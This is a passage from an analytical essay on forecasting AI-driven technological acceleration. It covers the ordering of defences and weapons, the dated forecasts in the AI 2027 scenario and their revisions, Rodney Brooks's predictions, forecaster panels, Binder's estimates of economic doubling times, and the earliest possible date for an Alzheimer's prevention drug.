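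One commenter on their note suggested a biological shortcut in which AI would design fruit-fly-sized insects that breed quickly and then merge, through something like metamorphosis, into large living robots. A thousand one-milligram flies, doubling every two days, would reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. One of the authors replied that metamorphosis changes a single animal and isn't known to combine millions of them, and that larger and more sophisticated animals consistently take longer to reproduce. Another commenter thought the design would require a far better understanding of biology than near-term AI could have. Even so, the author saw some chance of skipping the robot stage in favour of nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

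Shortcuts have upset forecasts before. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work or have worked with Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, consider what an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 would have predicted from the trends of the time.

| Advance | When the old trend would have delivered it |
|---|---|
| Weather simulations 45,000 times as fast | 2045 |
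| Protein predictions nearly as good as measurements | 2070s |
| About 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds | After more than a century |

AI had delivered all three by 2023, and the protein predictions came before the faster weather simulations. The table's dates were wrong by decades, and its order was partly wrong. The comparison is loose, because the weather forecast relies on faster computers alone and most of the compounds had been predicted by computer but not yet made in a laboratory. But in each case AI learned from existing data or calculations and so avoided much of the work on which the trend was based.

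A new technology can also shorten the tests that others need. Suppose a drug against ageing needs a 20-year trial and a new type of power station takes eight years to build. If researchers establish a reliable blood marker of ageing in year four, and a trial using the marker takes three years, the drug will be ready in year seven, before the power station. Finding the marker need not take long, because researchers might find it in old blood samples from people whom doctors have followed for decades. Before ranking projects by waiting time, a forecaster should ask which measuring tools, simulations and substitute tests might arrive during the longest waits.

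People can also choose the order. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. The United States was at war, so it spent its money on the bomb and exploded one in 1945, nine years before any nuclear power station supplied a public electricity grid. In peacetime, the power station might well have come first.

### Can people put the defence before the weapon?

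The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed making such choices deliberately. He thought people probably can't stop a useful technology forever, but they can affect how quickly it arrives and perhaps what arrives before it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) calls his policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

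The policy matters most when a weapon might arrive before the defence against it, and AI could make that more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon needs 15 years of thinking and one of waiting, and that the defence needs eight years of thinking and four of waiting. Today the defence is ready after 12 years and the weapon after 16. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster but leaves the waiting unchanged, the weapon is ready after 2.5 years and the defence after 4.8. The world then has no defence for more than two years, even though nobody favoured the weapon.

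Defences often take longer to arrive than attacks. Developers have to show that a vaccine is safe and then get it to millions of people, whereas an attacker doesn't need a regulator's permission. Military defences can also be slow. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They worry that an enemy with AI could find ways to defeat such systems faster than the United States could modify them. They think it would be safer to keep many different kinds of weapon ready, but admit that this could start an arms race.

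Political decisions take time too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Treaties that ban weapons are also a defence, and they take time to negotiate.

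One way to protect people without slowing anything down is to start the waiting periods for the defence early. In the invented example, the defence would be ready in time if its developers completed two years and four months of waiting before the AI arrived. They would need to know what weapon to expect, which is often impossible, but some defences work against many threats. Stocks of good masks and better ventilation would help against almost any virus that spreads through the air.

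AI could also be part of the defence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argues that if superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it might protect people from nanotechnology, so they would face only the danger of superintelligence itself. If nanotechnology came first, they would face both dangers in turn.

Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 percent. But a later superintelligence might be safer, because researchers would have had longer to work on it. If the extra time cut its risk to less than about 11 percent, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. The better order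 therefore depends on what researchers would achieve in the extra time, as well as on the two initial risks.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people can't leave every danger for AI to handle. Some dangers will arrive before there is a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. And some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are possible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins.

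How much the order matters depends on whether every weapon has a possible defence. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on technological risk, assumes that people would be safe if they discovered all possible technologies at once, including better ways to cooperate. On that assumption, only certain orders of discovery are dangerous, and broad progress helps by producing antidotes. The physicist Michael Nielsen is less sure. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he agrees that some dangers depend on order, such as whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles. But he also considers the possibility of a cheap, simple method of mass destruction that would be almost impossible to defend against. His extreme example, which he finds implausible, is a recipe for making a large black hole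 on Earth. The only protection against such a method would be to hold back the research leading to it.

Holding back research to prevent harm can also delay its benefits, because the same work often has good and bad uses. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), Bostrom named bioengineering among the fields he was worried about speeding up, but a funder who avoided the whole field would also delay vaccines. A funder could instead choose projects within the field, for example by supporting faster vaccine production rather than experiments that make viruses more dangerous. That choice could change the order in which effects arrive only if other funders and governments didn't pay for the experiments.

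## Which numerical forecasts can be defended?

A government that wants to stock masks before a new weapon arrives needs to know roughly how many years it has, which it can't learn from the order of events alone. Forecasters have offered several kinds of number. The boldest and best-known forecasts give the month in which a technology will arrive, while others give only the shortest time it could take.

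### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the company's research. The scenario has two endings. The table's dates after 2027 come from the ending in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

| Event in the scenario | Date |
|---|---|
| AI codes as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
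| AI does all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |
| Factories make a million robots a month | End of 2028 |
| Cures exist for most diseases | Late 2029 |
| Rings of satellites, made from planetary material, orbit the Sun | By 2035 |

AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. During 2027, the AI in its scenario goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing everyone at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so that year of progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, and every later date would shift with it.

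The robot figure is less extreme than it sounds. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts by converting a tenth of American car factories, which might give 100,000 robots a month, and expects a million a month by mid-2028. If production doubled every year, that tenfold rise would take more than three years, so most of it would have to come from converting more existing factories. The million also includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines, and American factories already build about a million cars a month.

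Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. It is easy to underestimate how much added details reduce a story's likelihood. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has an 11 percent chance of being right throughout.

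In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". By then the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the burst of AI progress from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story set in 2027, which was still his most likely single year, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

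### How the authors have revised them

In July 2025 the team changed its model, which moved the median for the March 2027 milestone a year and a half later. It later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

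In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that the world was moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It calculated that at 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Dividing the scenario's 23 months, from April 2025 to March 2027, by 0.75 gives a later date of about November 2027. The project's date is probably earlier because it used an easier milestone, which would have arrived a few months sooner in the scenario.

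The same update describes a simple way to forecast the automated coder. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until u reaches the level of an automated coder. If u is now u₀, the doubling time is d months and the target is u*, the wait in months is

d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses are u₀ = 2, d = 5 and u* = 20. The table shows the results, counting from August 2026, and how they differ when one guess changes.

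| Guess | Wait in months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| AI now speeds programmers up 4 times | 13 | September 2027 |
| AI now speeds them up 1.04 times | 44 | April 2030 |
| u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs u = 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Each of these alternatives has some basis. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards. The full model gives 32. So uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today is enough to move the date by two and a half years.

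Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, give much the same date. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Another member of the team, Brendan, found the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60 percent.

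The team also said in August that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecast conditional, so it wouldn't be wrong if an automated coder arrived only in 2035 because governments had slowed AI down. In the team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the United States and China agree to hold it back. Rodriguez and Cox describe this scenario as what the team thinks should happen, so 2040 isn't a revised forecast.

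Kokotajlo's record deserves some weight. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years that predicted $100 million training runs, American limits on chip exports and AI that reasons in written steps. He was less accurate about when things would happen than about what would happen. He expected the export limits in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda, which did not appear.

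### Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has publicly graded his own predictions since January 2018. In most of them, he predicted only that something would happen no earlier than a given year. In a few, he predicted that something would happen by a given year, and in some, that it wouldn't happen before 2050, when he will be 95. In the summer of 2026, he declared several of his predictions correct ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

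He had said, for example, that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He had also said that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5 percent.

This is a good record compared with the optimists of 2018, but the format of the predictions helps Brooks. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so a forecaster could avoid most errors by giving the year 2100 for everything, though such forecasts would be useless. Brooks's "by" dates are riskier and have been less accurate. He expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business had stopped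 flying to build new vehicles and the other paused its programme for two years to work on a Moon lander.

Whether a forecast has come true can also depend on how its terms are defined. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi would offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say the company already offers this, but Brooks doesn't count its cars as truly driverless because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or turn the other way.

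Brooks's reasons for expecting slowness are more useful than his score. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse processes of very different lengths. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid lab demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, machines take longer, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, yet Waymo, the American leader, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he calls tiny compared with the number of cars there.

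When a commenter asked whether AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that everyone thinks their own time is different. History supports him, but his periods come from a world in which people did all the research, and the ten to twenty years he gives for an idea to mature are mostly spent thinking. His deployment figures should stay accurate for longer, because they include years of building supply chains and persuading customers to change how they work. But they would also be wrong if robots could build the factories.

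### What have panels of forecasters said?

A probability from a group of forecasters is a weaker claim than a date. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, fitting six years of progress into two. Forecasting experts put the chance at 20 percent, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on many kinds of questions, put it at 8 percent.

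The question was about AI, so neither figure is the probability that medicine or materials science will speed up. But it is relevant to *AI 2027*, in which AI progress reaches about five times its normal pace by June 2027. Two years at five times the normal pace would also be two years at at least three times, so nobody can consistently give the fivefold speedup a higher probability than the threefold one over the same period.

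The outcome may not settle which group was better. If the speed-up happens, it will favour the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1, because they gave that outcome 92% and the experts gave it 80%. A forecaster's skill at giving low probabilities can be judged only over many questions.

Panels have underestimated the speed of AI progress on earlier questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median estimate was 2.3 percent and the experts' was 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

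The institute also published a study in 2025 in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the forecasters expected AI to reach that level no sooner than 2030. Tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

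That mistake about timing doesn't affect the 1.5 percent estimate, because the experts made it conditional on AI reaching that level, whenever that happened. The estimate may still be wrong, because solving written problems differs from working at a bench, and chatbots gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial. But someone who used the study for planning in 2025 could keep the conditional estimate and discard the date.

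Both misses concerned tests that AI systems take on a computer. They don't show that panels underestimate the speed of real-world effects by as much, and Brooks has predicted those effects well by expecting delays.

### Designing the technology first

Panels seldom explain how hard a particular invention would be. Exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether and how a technology that nobody can yet build could be built, starts from that question. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed combining it with explicit assumptions about AI, in three steps:

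1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Epoch's example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do, for instance that each copy can replace a remote worker and runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The assumptions could also cover how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
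3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

The second step gives s in T = W + C/s, and the third requires estimates of C and W for one particular project. A reader who disagrees about the AI can then change s without changing C or W.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is an example of such a study. He showed that a rocket's starting mass, divided by its mass when the fuel has gone, equals e^(v/u), where v is the speed it gains and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a v of about 8 kilometres per second, ignoring losses to air and gravity. Burning hydrogen in oxygen gives a u of about 4.4, so each tonne in orbit needs about six tonnes at launch. Gunpowder gives a u of about 1, so each tonne in orbit needs about 3,000. Engineers could therefore rule out gunpowder and pursue liquid fuel decades before they could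 build a rocket that could reach orbit.

In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals to almost the whole world. Epoch estimates that he was about 19 years ahead of the technology. He was right about the orbit and the coverage but wrongly expected the satellites to need crews on board. A design can show that something is possible without correctly predicting how people will do it.

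Epoch's other precedent is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Using a self-copying probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart, they argued that within decades people could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. The study shows how ambitious the method can be, but it adds nothing to the method's record of success because nobody has launched such a project.

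Epoch concedes that a full list of attempts might look much worse than these hand-picked ones. Compiling one would be hard, because delay can't disprove a claim that something is possible if the claim has no deadline. Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, and nobody has built it. This is evidence that it is difficult or that few people have tried, but it doesn't show that his physics was wrong.

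Epoch argues that its method doesn't require modelling an intelligence far above our own, which critics often say is impossible. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too. The inference doesn't work in reverse. If the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the study has only identified the ability that would make the difference, as Epoch acknowledges. The method is therefore better at finding a time by which AIs could finish than a time before which they could not. Whether they do finish by then also depends on someone wanting the technology and paying for it.

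### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Epoch knows of only one public study of the kind it wants, by the physicist Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He asked how fast a power system could grow if robots supplied all the labour. The limit he uses is the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to build another. A fleet of panels can double sooner, in about seven days, because each new panel starts contributing at once. Better design can change both numbers, but even a very intelligent designer can't make panels alone power their own growth faster than the ratio between them allows.

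Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year, since old panels matter little in a fleet that doubles every few months. Including overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about 0.90 megajoules to build per watt of average output. One watt for a day is 0.0864 megajoules, so the payback time is 0.90/0.0864, or 10.4 days. Adding the energy to build the factories, and the delays while materials move through them, gives a doubling time of about 16 days.

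The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It would also exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a little over five times what the world uses now, unless engineers found substitutes or extracted iodine from seawater. A larger limitation is that the doubling time applies only to power stations. Binder estimates that with today's technology, and factories running at emergency rates, an automated economy could double in about seven months. Making all energy free would shorten that to only five and a half months, because growth would then be limited by machine tools and steel. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, which he finds harder to calculate from physics.

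For the economy as a whole, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's tables for 2017, which record how Americans make things by showing what each of 402 industries bought from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief invented such tables and in 1945 used them to project the country's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs.

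For example, suppose one robot takes a year to assemble another, each new robot needs two tonnes of steel, and a robot working in a steel mill makes four tonnes a year. Each new robot then takes 1.5 robot-years of work, with one year of assembly and half a year of steelmaking. If every robot starts work as soon as it is finished, the number of robots grows at a rate of 1/1.5 a year and doubles in about twelve and a half months. If each steelmaking robot made ten times as much steel, a new robot would take 1.05 robot-years of work, and the doubling time would fall to under nine months.

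Binder's real tables give a similar answer. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work, with no new technology.

| Further assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Owners reinvest all of it | Roughly 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Owners reinvest half | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
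| The economy starts as it is today, with few robots | Several years for the first doubling |

The last row matters most for anyone measuring time from the AI's arrival. Today's factories make few robots, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years.

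The calculation assumes that robots can do physical work. Brooks disputes this in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expecting the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Binder thinks robots have lacked good control more than good hands. People have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks in place of a hand, and since the 1940s operators have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms.

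Binder has a partial answer even if Brooks is right. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But this limit depends on the share of tasks that people must do. If they had to do a third of factory tasks, output could grow only threefold, which is a large boom but less than two doublings.

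Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He is right about the calculations, which assume that AI can do the work and that owners choose to reinvest. Estimating the likelihood of an explosion requires a probability for each assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance of such AI by 2040, a 50 percent chance that robots can then do nearly all factory work, and a 50 percent chance that governments and owners let the growth happen. The chance of all three is 15 percent. Someone else could defend 2 percent or 50 percent while accepting every figure in the tables.

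Binder thinks a ban would fail because the profits would be enormous and some country would always allow the robots. That is a reason to raise the last of those three probabilities, but he gives no number for it, and he says nobody knows whether the AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Given his work, nobody can confidently claim that physical production can't double in a year or two without saying which industry would hold the others back or which tasks robots can't do.

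### The earliest date for a drug against a slow disease

An earliest-possible date is a weaker claim than any of these, because it sets C/s to zero and counts only the unavoidable waits. A step that can run alongside a longer one adds no time, and a step of uncertain length counts at its shortest defensible length.

Suppose a project aims to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy older people, and AI supplies the right drug molecule on the first day. The obvious precedent for the length of the main trial is the A4 study, in which volunteers received a drug or a placebo for 240 weeks, or about 55 months. They had early signs of the disease in their brains but no symptoms. One column of the table assumes that every avoidable delay has been removed, and the other assumes a fast project under today's rules. The two months for early tests and the year for enrolment are assumptions.

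| Step | Every avoidable delay removed | Fast, under today's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Brief animal tests, then first doses in people | 2 months | Runs during the next step |
| Long safety study in animals | Runs alongside the trial | 9 months |
| Enrolling the volunteers | 0 | 12 months |
| Treating and following them | 55 months | 55 months |
| Regulator's decision, at priority speed | 0 | 8 months |
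| Total | 57 months | 84 months |

The drug would therefore arrive no sooner than four and three quarter years after the AI, or seven years under today's rules. Both figures are optimistic. The A4 study began treating people in 2014 but did not report until 2023 because enrolment took years, and it found that its drug did not slow memory loss.

These limits can be used to check a bolder forecast, *AI 2027*, in which AI much better than any human arrives in December 2027. Adding 57 months gives September 2032, and adding 84 gives December 2034. A drug like this one can't be among the cures in the scenario by late 2029 unless one of the assumptions in the table fails.

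The weakest assumption is that regulators will wait to see whether people's memories decline. In January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration gave early approval to lecanemab, a drug for people who already have mild symptoms, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from their brains. If regulators also accepted a marker measured after 18 months for the preventive drug, the totals would fall to 20 and 47 months, or August 2029 and November 2031 counting from December 2027. The scenario's date would then be just possible, but only if almost every institutional delay were also removed.

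Such a drug would have arrived without proof that it prevents the disease. Lecanemab's makers later showed that it slows decline somewhat. Aducanumab won approval on the same kind of evidence in 2021, but its maker gave up on it three years later without settling whether it helped. Doctors could be able to prescribe the preventive drug three years before anyone has shown that it works.

The 55 months could also shrink if many more people took part, since small differences in memory would show up sooner, or if the drug restored lost memory instead of preserving it. For some discoveries, the necessary follow-up data may already exist. In Wales, a national programme made people born just after 2 September 1933 eligible for a shingles vaccine, but not those born just before. Researchers compared the two groups using health records from seven years that had already passed when they began, and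 reported in 2025 that the vaccine appeared to cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth. An AI that searched medical records for similar natural experiments might find that a drug already in use prevents a slow disease, and W for that discovery would be close to zero.

That route isn't available for a molecule nobody has ever taken. For such a molecule, a forecaster can publish the 57 months and say what would overturn it, mainly a marker that has correctly predicted memory loss for several drugs that work in different ways. Researchers would need finished trials of those drugs to establish such a marker, so there should be some warning before the limit is overturned.
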